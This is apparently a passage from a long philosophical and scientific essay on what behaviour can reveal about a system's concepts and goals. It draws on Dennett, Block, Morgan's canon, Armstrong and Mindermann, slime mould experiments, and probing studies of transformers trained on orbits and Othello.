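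An agent could consist of a huge table that lists the correct action for every combination of goal and history. The observer could set it the goals with the green and red buttons and recover the figure of 70%. Yet no entry in the table contains that figure, and the agent never consults it. The information is spread over many entries, and only the observer puts it together. Similarly, a railway timetable is not a map, but people can use it to estimate which towns are far apart.

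No real agent could store such a table. According to Cifuentes, the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, so even the number of digits needed to write that number down grows exponentially. A realistically sized agent has to produce its choices from something far more compact. A model of the world that it consults for every goal is an obvious candidate, so the theorem makes such a model more likely in practice, but it does not rule out other compact arrangements in which the same information is mixed in with everything else.

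A model of the world contains the probability that each action leads to each result, but it does not specify which actions to take, so it is also not a plan. The theorem does not show that agents must represent their goals either, because it assumes that the agent receives each goal as an input.

The theorem does not cover the Sokoban network, because it always had the same goal. Even so, it learned to represent its next pushes and to compare at least some of them before it moved.

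## What behaviour can show about a system's concepts

The designer of a chess program once complained to the philosopher Daniel Dennett that a rival's program thought it should get its queen out early. This description was useful because an opponent could prepare for the queen. But as Dennett pointed out in *Brainstorms* (1978), nothing in the program stated that the queen should come out early. The program represented positions and moves, and the habit resulted from how it handled them.

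Suppose a chess program prefers positions in which its pieces can reach more squares. A queen can't move at all at the start of the game, but it can reach 27 squares from the middle of an empty board. The program will therefore tend to bring its queen out early, although it has no rule about queens. Bringing the queen out early is an implicit goal, and an opponent who thought the program represented that goal separately would be wrong.

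Dennett was criticising Jerry Fodor's view that thinking consists of operations on explicit inner symbols. Fodor replied in *Psychosemantics* (1987) that a system must explicitly represent what it is thinking about, but not the rules that take it from one thought to the next. The chess program explicitly represents the board, so on Fodor's view the example does not refute him. Whether or not his reply succeeds, a true description of what a system tends to do may not match anything stored inside it.

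### Predicting a system from its reasons

Dennett called the opponent's method the *intentional stance*. One assumes that a system has the beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation, and predicts that it will act rationally on them. An engineer could instead predict the program's moves from its code, and a physicist could predict them from the currents in the chips, but both would take far longer. Dennett held that any system whose behaviour this method reliably predicts really has beliefs and desires.

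One objection is that this makes it too easy for something to count as having beliefs. Dennett raised it himself with the example of a lectern, which one could describe as wanting to stay where it is. He answered that the description adds nothing, because we can make the same prediction by treating the lectern as a piece of furniture.

The stance is useful for predicting a slime mould's behaviour. If we assume that a plasmodium wants food and dislikes light, we can predict roughly where it will go without calculating pressures. But a plasmodium sometimes keeps the longer of two tubes. Someone who assumed that it wanted the shortest route would not expect this mistake, whereas some versions of the tube-flow model allow it. Even when the stance predicts correctly, this does not show whether the cell searched a map or its tubes simply widened.

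### A machine that looks up its answers

Ned Block described an extreme case in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), a machine that holds typed conversations using only a list. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation up to a certain length. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with that remark and prints the next line. It repeats the search after each new remark, using everything typed so far. The machine could pass for an intelligent person, but Block thought it had no intelligence.

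The usual reply to Block's lookup-table machine is that nobody could build it. If a person can make any of 1,000 remarks at each turn, 27 turns require about 10^81 entries, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. So we can be confident that anything we meet that converses well is not a lookup table of this kind. Block accepted that the machine was impossible in practice, but his argument against defining intelligence in terms of behaviour only required it to be conceivable.

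Millière and Buckner (2026) apply the reply to systems like ChatGPT in their survey *The Philosophy of Language Models*. Language models memorise some of their training text word for word, but they can memorise only a limited amount, and they also produce text that was not in their training data.

The reply is much weaker for simple tasks. A table for choosing the shorter arm of a two-arm maze needs only two entries, one for each side the shorter arm can be on. Most of the tasks experimenters have set slime moulds are closer to this maze than to a conversation, so we can't rule out a very simple mechanism by arguing that the table would be too large.

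### Should the lower explanation win?

Psychologists who study animals have long had a rule for such cases, known as *Morgan's canon*. C. Lloyd Morgan proposed in 1894 that nobody should explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one is enough. For ravens, the canon favours Lind's learned values over planning, and for *Portia* it favours the horizontal-line rule.

The main objection to Morgan's Canon is that it guards against only one kind of mistake. The primatologist Frans de Waal coined the word "anthropodenial" for the opposite mistake, refusing to recognise traits that animals share with people. In *Doing away with Morgan's Canon* (2008), the philosopher Simon Fitzpatrick proposed following the evidence instead, and accepting neither explanation if the evidence does not favour one. This seems right. A lower explanation can account for a result without being true, so finding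 one is a reason to run another experiment.

The canon also settles less than it seems to. In *Slime mould*, Vallverdú, Castro and colleagues (2017) appeal to it to avoid anthropomorphism, yet they conclude that slime moulds have knowledge and a "proto-consciousness". One of their reasons is that a living system evaluates its surroundings, while a thermostat only responds automatically. But the models of flow and tube width explain the slime mould's behaviour in the filled maze without such evaluation, so on the usual reading of the canon those models should be preferred.

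### Three goals that produce one route

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned both problems into mathematics. They wanted to know whether a machine could work out what people want by watching what they do. Suppose it has already watched for long enough to predict a person's action in every situation. They call this complete pattern of behaviour a policy, π. It results from a goal R, which gives every action in every situation a value between −1 and 1, and a decision procedure p, which turns the goal into behaviour:

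p(R) = π

The machine has to infer the decision procedure p and the goal R from the behaviour π. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any goal, some decision procedure turns that goal into that behaviour. The proof is very short, because one can always choose a procedure that produces π whatever the goal is.

A maze with a short arm and a long arm shows how this works. Three quite different systems always take the short arm:

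| System | Value of the short arm | Value of the long arm | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A seeker of short routes | 1 | −1 | It takes the arm with the higher value |
| A perfectly mistaken seeker of long routes | −1 | 1 | It takes the arm with the lower value |
| A fixed rule with no goal | 0 | 0 | It takes the short arm whatever the values are |

Swapping the arms would reveal a fixed rule such as "turn left". But the rule here already covers every maze, so swapping the arms, lengthening them or running the test a thousand times makes no difference.

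Natural selection also does little to distinguish the perfectly mistaken organism from one that seeks short routes. Both take exactly the same routes, so they would survive equally well.

Preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour does not reveal their goal. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Suppose the shortest program for a person's behaviour is 1,000 bits long. Any goal and procedure that together produce this behaviour cannot be much shorter than 1,000 bits, because running the procedure on the goal gives the behaviour and adds hardly anything to the program. The fixed rule with a goal of zero is just the behaviour with a zero attached, so it takes up little more than 1,000 bits and is always among the simplest explanations. Reversing both the goal and the procedure adds only a couple of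 minus signs, so a person's real goal and its exact opposite are about equally simple.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that a realistic account of a person is much longer than the simplest one. It would have to specify every bias, including how far the last digits of someone's social security number shift the price they will pay for chocolate. All these comparisons of length depend on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the right answer is the shortest. The result covers languages in which operations such as reversing a sign need only a short program.

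In daily life, people work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions that don't come from observation alone, such as what counts as roughly rational. An observer who assumes that systems are rarely wrong every time can dismiss the idea that a system seeks long routes but always fails to take them, but that assumption comes from the observer.

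An experimenter who could swap the two values stored in each system could find out whether the system uses a stored value. After the swap, the seeker of short routes and the mistaken seeker of long routes would both take the long arm, while the system with the fixed rule would still take the short arm. The swap can't distinguish the two seekers, because they differ only in whether a high number means "wanted" or "unwanted". Outcome devaluation makes a similar change from outside the system.

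### A third food changes the preference

Even if behaviour doesn't identify a goal exactly, it might show which things a system prefers. Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman tested this in 2011 by adding a poor food to a choice between two better ones. According to National Geographic's *Brainless slime mould makes decisions like humans*, plasmodia first chose a 3% oatmeal mixture in the dark about as often as a 5% mixture in bright light. When the researchers added a 1% mixture in the dark, few plasmodia chose it, but about 80% now chose the 3% mixture and about 20% the 5% mixture.

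Fixed values can't easily explain this shift. Suppose each food has a value, and a plasmodium chooses it with a probability proportional to that value. The even split would then mean the 3% and 5% foods have the same value. Adding a third food might take some choices from both, but the rest should still split evenly. Instead, the ratio went from about 1:1 to about 4:1, which violates the assumption economists call *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.

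Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational?* describes a different starting point, in which starved plasmodia already preferred one of the two foods and chose it much more often after a third was added. In both accounts, the third food changed how the plasmodia chose between the other two.

National Geographic concludes that the slime mould gives its options no intrinsic value and compares them with one another. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* (Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues, 2011) explains such shifts without any such comparison. In their model, the more a system has committed to an option, the faster its commitment to that option grows, as when flow widens a tube. Commitment to every option also decays at a constant rate.

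A small example shows why the number of options matters. Let X₁ be the commitment to option 1, and suppose that it changes according to

dX₁/dt = F × (1 + X₁)² / S − X₁

where S is the sum of (1 + X)² over all the options, and F is the strength of the feedback. The other options follow the same rule, and all are equally good. With F at 2.5 and two options, an even split is unstable. Whichever option gets slightly ahead ends up with a commitment of 2 and the other with 0.5, a split of 80% to 20%. With three options and the same F, commitment settles at a third each. In this example, an even split becomes unstable only when F is greater than the number of options.

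Nicolis and colleagues found that a system picks the best option most reliably when its feedback is near this kind of threshold. If the feedback is much stronger, an option that gets an early lead wins even if it is slightly worse. A third option raises the threshold, so feedback that is too strong for choosing well between two foods may be about right for three, and the better food then wins more often. This could explain the slime mould's behaviour if the 3% food in the dark was slightly better all along, but the explanation is untested because Nicolis and colleagues did not fit their model to the oatmeal figures.

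They also point out that *Temnothorax* ants, whose feedback is weaker when they choose a nest, keep the same preferences when the number of options grows. We would expect this if strong feedback causes the shift.

Inconsistent choices don't rule out a stable goal. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014) shows that an animal getting food at the highest possible rate can still change its preference when another option appears. This is because the foods on offer now are a clue to what will be available soon, which can affect which one is worth taking.

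Sometimes no ranking fits the choices. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports that a tiny worm preferred one odour to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. The paper traces this circular preference to effects within single sensory neurons. A researcher who had tested only two of the three pairs would have inferred a consistent ranking.

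### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Concepts are harder to infer from behaviour than preferences are, because a concept has to be reusable across many tasks. Johannes Kepler could predict where the planets would be from the shapes of their orbits. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation gives the same orbits, but one can also use it to work out forces, tides and the paths of falling stones. Good predictions of orbits therefore do not show whether someone has Newton's concept of force.

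Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this with an artificial network. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million sequences of positions from simulated solar systems. It learned to predict the next position in systems it had never met, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² measures how much of the variation the predictions account for, and 1 is perfect.)

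They then gave the network a little further training, this time to predict the force on a planet. The forces follow Newton's law,

F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, and r is the distance between them. A network that already used this law should need few examples to learn the new task. The researchers supplied 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, and the network's predictions for the rest were poor.

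In a larger test, Vafa and colleagues searched for the formula that best described the network's predictions of the size of the force. They got a different formula for each of five samples of simulated solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. They also ran the procedure with a simple program that had the true masses, positions and velocities. It recovered Newton's law all five times, so the task was possible.

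In a smaller version of the experiment, three language models from 2025, since superseded, each received the positions of a planet and ten values of the force, and had to fill in the other 440. Most of the results were poor. But the prompt did not label the numbers as forces, so a model able to use Newton's law might still not have applied it.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute the orbit network's failure to the way it received its data. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own arbitrary starting code, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. It learned only a rough map of space, which would make distances very hard to work out.

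Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead, and added noise to the positions during training so that small errors would not build up. They also varied how many past positions the network could use. Two are enough for a prediction based on force:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The simulations used a time step of 0.2. At a distance of 1 from the sun, the acceleration was 1, so the last term shifted the planet by 0.04. At a distance of 2, the shift was only 0.01.

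A probe could read the force almost perfectly from a network that could use only two positions, with an R² of about 0.999, but the R² for the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse was about 0.9. With 100 positions, the R² was about 0.998 for the ellipse and 0.9 for the force. The first network was therefore more Newtonian and the second more Keplerian. Both predicted orbits, but the Keplerian one was more accurate over long stretches.

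These are only probe results, but they show that two networks trained on the same task can differ greatly internally. They are also evidence against reading the 2025 result as a limit on what transformers can learn.

### What language models know

The same dispute arises over whether language models have minds. Some philosophers argue directly from the models' behaviour. According to Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever infer from the models' ability to answer questions and make suggestions that they have beliefs and desires.

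Goldstein and Levinstein collect the conditions that existing theories set for a representation and check each one against research on the internal workings of language models. An inner state must, among other things, carry information about the world, affect behaviour, and have a structure that mirrors what it represents. They conclude that language models have robust representations. Whether the models also have beliefs and desires depends on whether their outputs are stable enough to count as the pursuit of goals. Goldstein and Levinstein find behaviour in games suggestive on this point, but not decisive.

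Researchers trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They could still use probes on the network's activity to tell whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%.

Vafa and colleagues tested networks of this kind differently. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained a network on 100 labelled examples. Different orders of moves can lead to the same board, and a network that organised its knowledge by boards should then give all those sequences the same label. On a scale from 0 for an uninformative network to 1 for a perfect one, a transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.703 and an untrained one scored 0.708, so learning the game had not helped.

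The researchers suspect that the networks group together boards that allow the same legal moves. A network can predict legal moves without telling these boards apart. When the researchers trained one network to draw the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but the board it drew still allowed the same legal moves as the real one.

Although the transformer trained on Othello did not treat the board as the basic unit of the game, it could reuse some information about the board on new tasks. It was right 95.6% of the time when judging which colour had more pieces, compared with 75.4% for the untrained transformer. It also did better on two other tasks that depended on the board.

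Millière and Buckner warn against settling such questions by pointing to how a system was trained. If a model was trained to predict words, it doesn't follow that it can do nothing else, and they call this inference the "redescription fallacy". The training objective doesn't fully describe what a system does, so one has to study the trained model.

### Where the explanations disagree

A plasmodium would end up on the shortest route through a maze whether it searched an inner map or its tubes widened as more fluid flowed through them.

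Even a more demanding test can fail to distinguish perceiving length from a simpler mechanism. Reid describes an experiment by Mori and Koaze in which *Physarum* chose between a short and a long way round a ring. It kept choosing the short way when they changed the size of the ring, so the choice seemed to depend on the ratio of the two lengths rather than the difference in millimetres. People and other animals often judge sizes in the same way, but this similarity does not show that the cell perceives length. The tube-flow model also predicts the result, because doubling the ring doubles both arms and leaves each arm's share of the flow unchanged.

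Öz suggests a better test, which would use arms of equal length. Searching a map gives no reason to prefer either arm, however wide the tubes are at the start, but in the flow model with μ at 1 or above, the wider tube keeps its advantage.

Suppose an experimenter makes 20 such rings, each with one tube wider than the other. Allowing for some irregularity in real tubes, say that the flow model predicts the wider tube will win 90% of the time, and the map model 50%. If the wider tube wins in 18 of the 20, that result is

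(0.9¹⁸ × 0.1²) / 0.5²⁰ ≈ 1,570

times as probable under the flow model. In a maze with unequal arms, both models might predict the short route 95% of the time. The ratio would then be 1, however many mazes the experimenter ran.

If μ is below 1, the two tubes even out, so an even result would not rule out every version of the flow model. A planner might also prefer a wide tube because food moves through it more easily. The experimenter would therefore have to state exactly what each hypothesis predicts before starting.

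In *Decision-making without a brain*, Reid, MacDonald and colleagues (2016) gave *Physarum* a version of the two-armed bandit, a problem in which an organism has to sample two options to find out which gives more reward. They then used Bayesian model selection to compare how well rival decision rules accounted for its choices. They concluded that *Physarum* compares the quality of its options and combines information from repeated samples. The method can support one rule over another, but it can't show that the cell has a representation of either option, since a physical process could follow the same rule without one.

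### How much each kind of evidence is worth

Evidence about a system's concepts runs roughly from weak to strong as follows:

| Evidence | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One success | That the task is beyond the system | Luck, memorised answers and every mechanism that solves this task |
| Success on varied new tasks | Luck and narrow memorisation | Different general mechanisms that give the same answers |
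| A test on which rival explanations disagree | The explanations that predicted wrongly | Explanations that nobody has thought of |
| A change to one inner state | That the state plays no part in the behaviour | Whether the researcher has labelled the state correctly |

A language model should continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is". A single correct answer shows little about whether it has learned the grammar, since the phrase may have been in its training data. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment in which models were trained only on text where the subject and verb were next to each other. The models still made the verb agree with its subject in new sentences where many words separated the two.

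The phrase "the keys to the cabinet" can distinguish two explanations of how a model chooses the next verb. A model that matches the verb to the nearest noun, "cabinet", will write "is", while one that has identified the subject, "keys", will write "are". Researchers have also erased information about singular and plural from a model's activity and found that its verbs agreed with their subjects less often, which is good evidence that the model uses this information.

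The order is not strict. A well-designed devaluation test gives better evidence about a rat's goal than a crude injury to its brain would, because many kinds of damage could stop a rat from pressing a lever. The strongest cases combine the two methods. For example, researchers changed the path channels of the Sokoban network, and the player took the route they had written in.

For *Physarum*, there is plenty of evidence from single successes and some from varied tasks. The experiments with slime-coated agar and with the fourth cold spell were designed to distinguish between explanations, but neither tested for a represented route or goal. Nobody has yet found a candidate representation inside a plasmodium that an experiment could alter.

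### Finding nothing explicit

It would be equally wrong to conclude that a system lacks an ability just because nobody has found an explicit representation of it. The chess program contains no instruction to bring its queen out early, but it still does so.

A search may also fail because of what the researchers looked for. One can describe an Othello board by which squares are black and which are white, or by which belong to the player whose turn it is. Vafa and colleagues note that probes gave different results for these two descriptions, although both contain the same information once one knows whose turn it is. A researcher who tried only the less suitable one could have concluded that the network did not keep track of the board.

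Poor performance is equally ambiguous. Millière and Buckner point out that a system can fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. This may partly explain why the language models that received unlabelled forces failed, and a plasmodium may likewise fail because it is too full to forage. Testing the orbit networks only for force would have been a mistake. The network that represented force more clearly was less accurate over long stretches than the other, which had mostly learned the shape of the ellipse.
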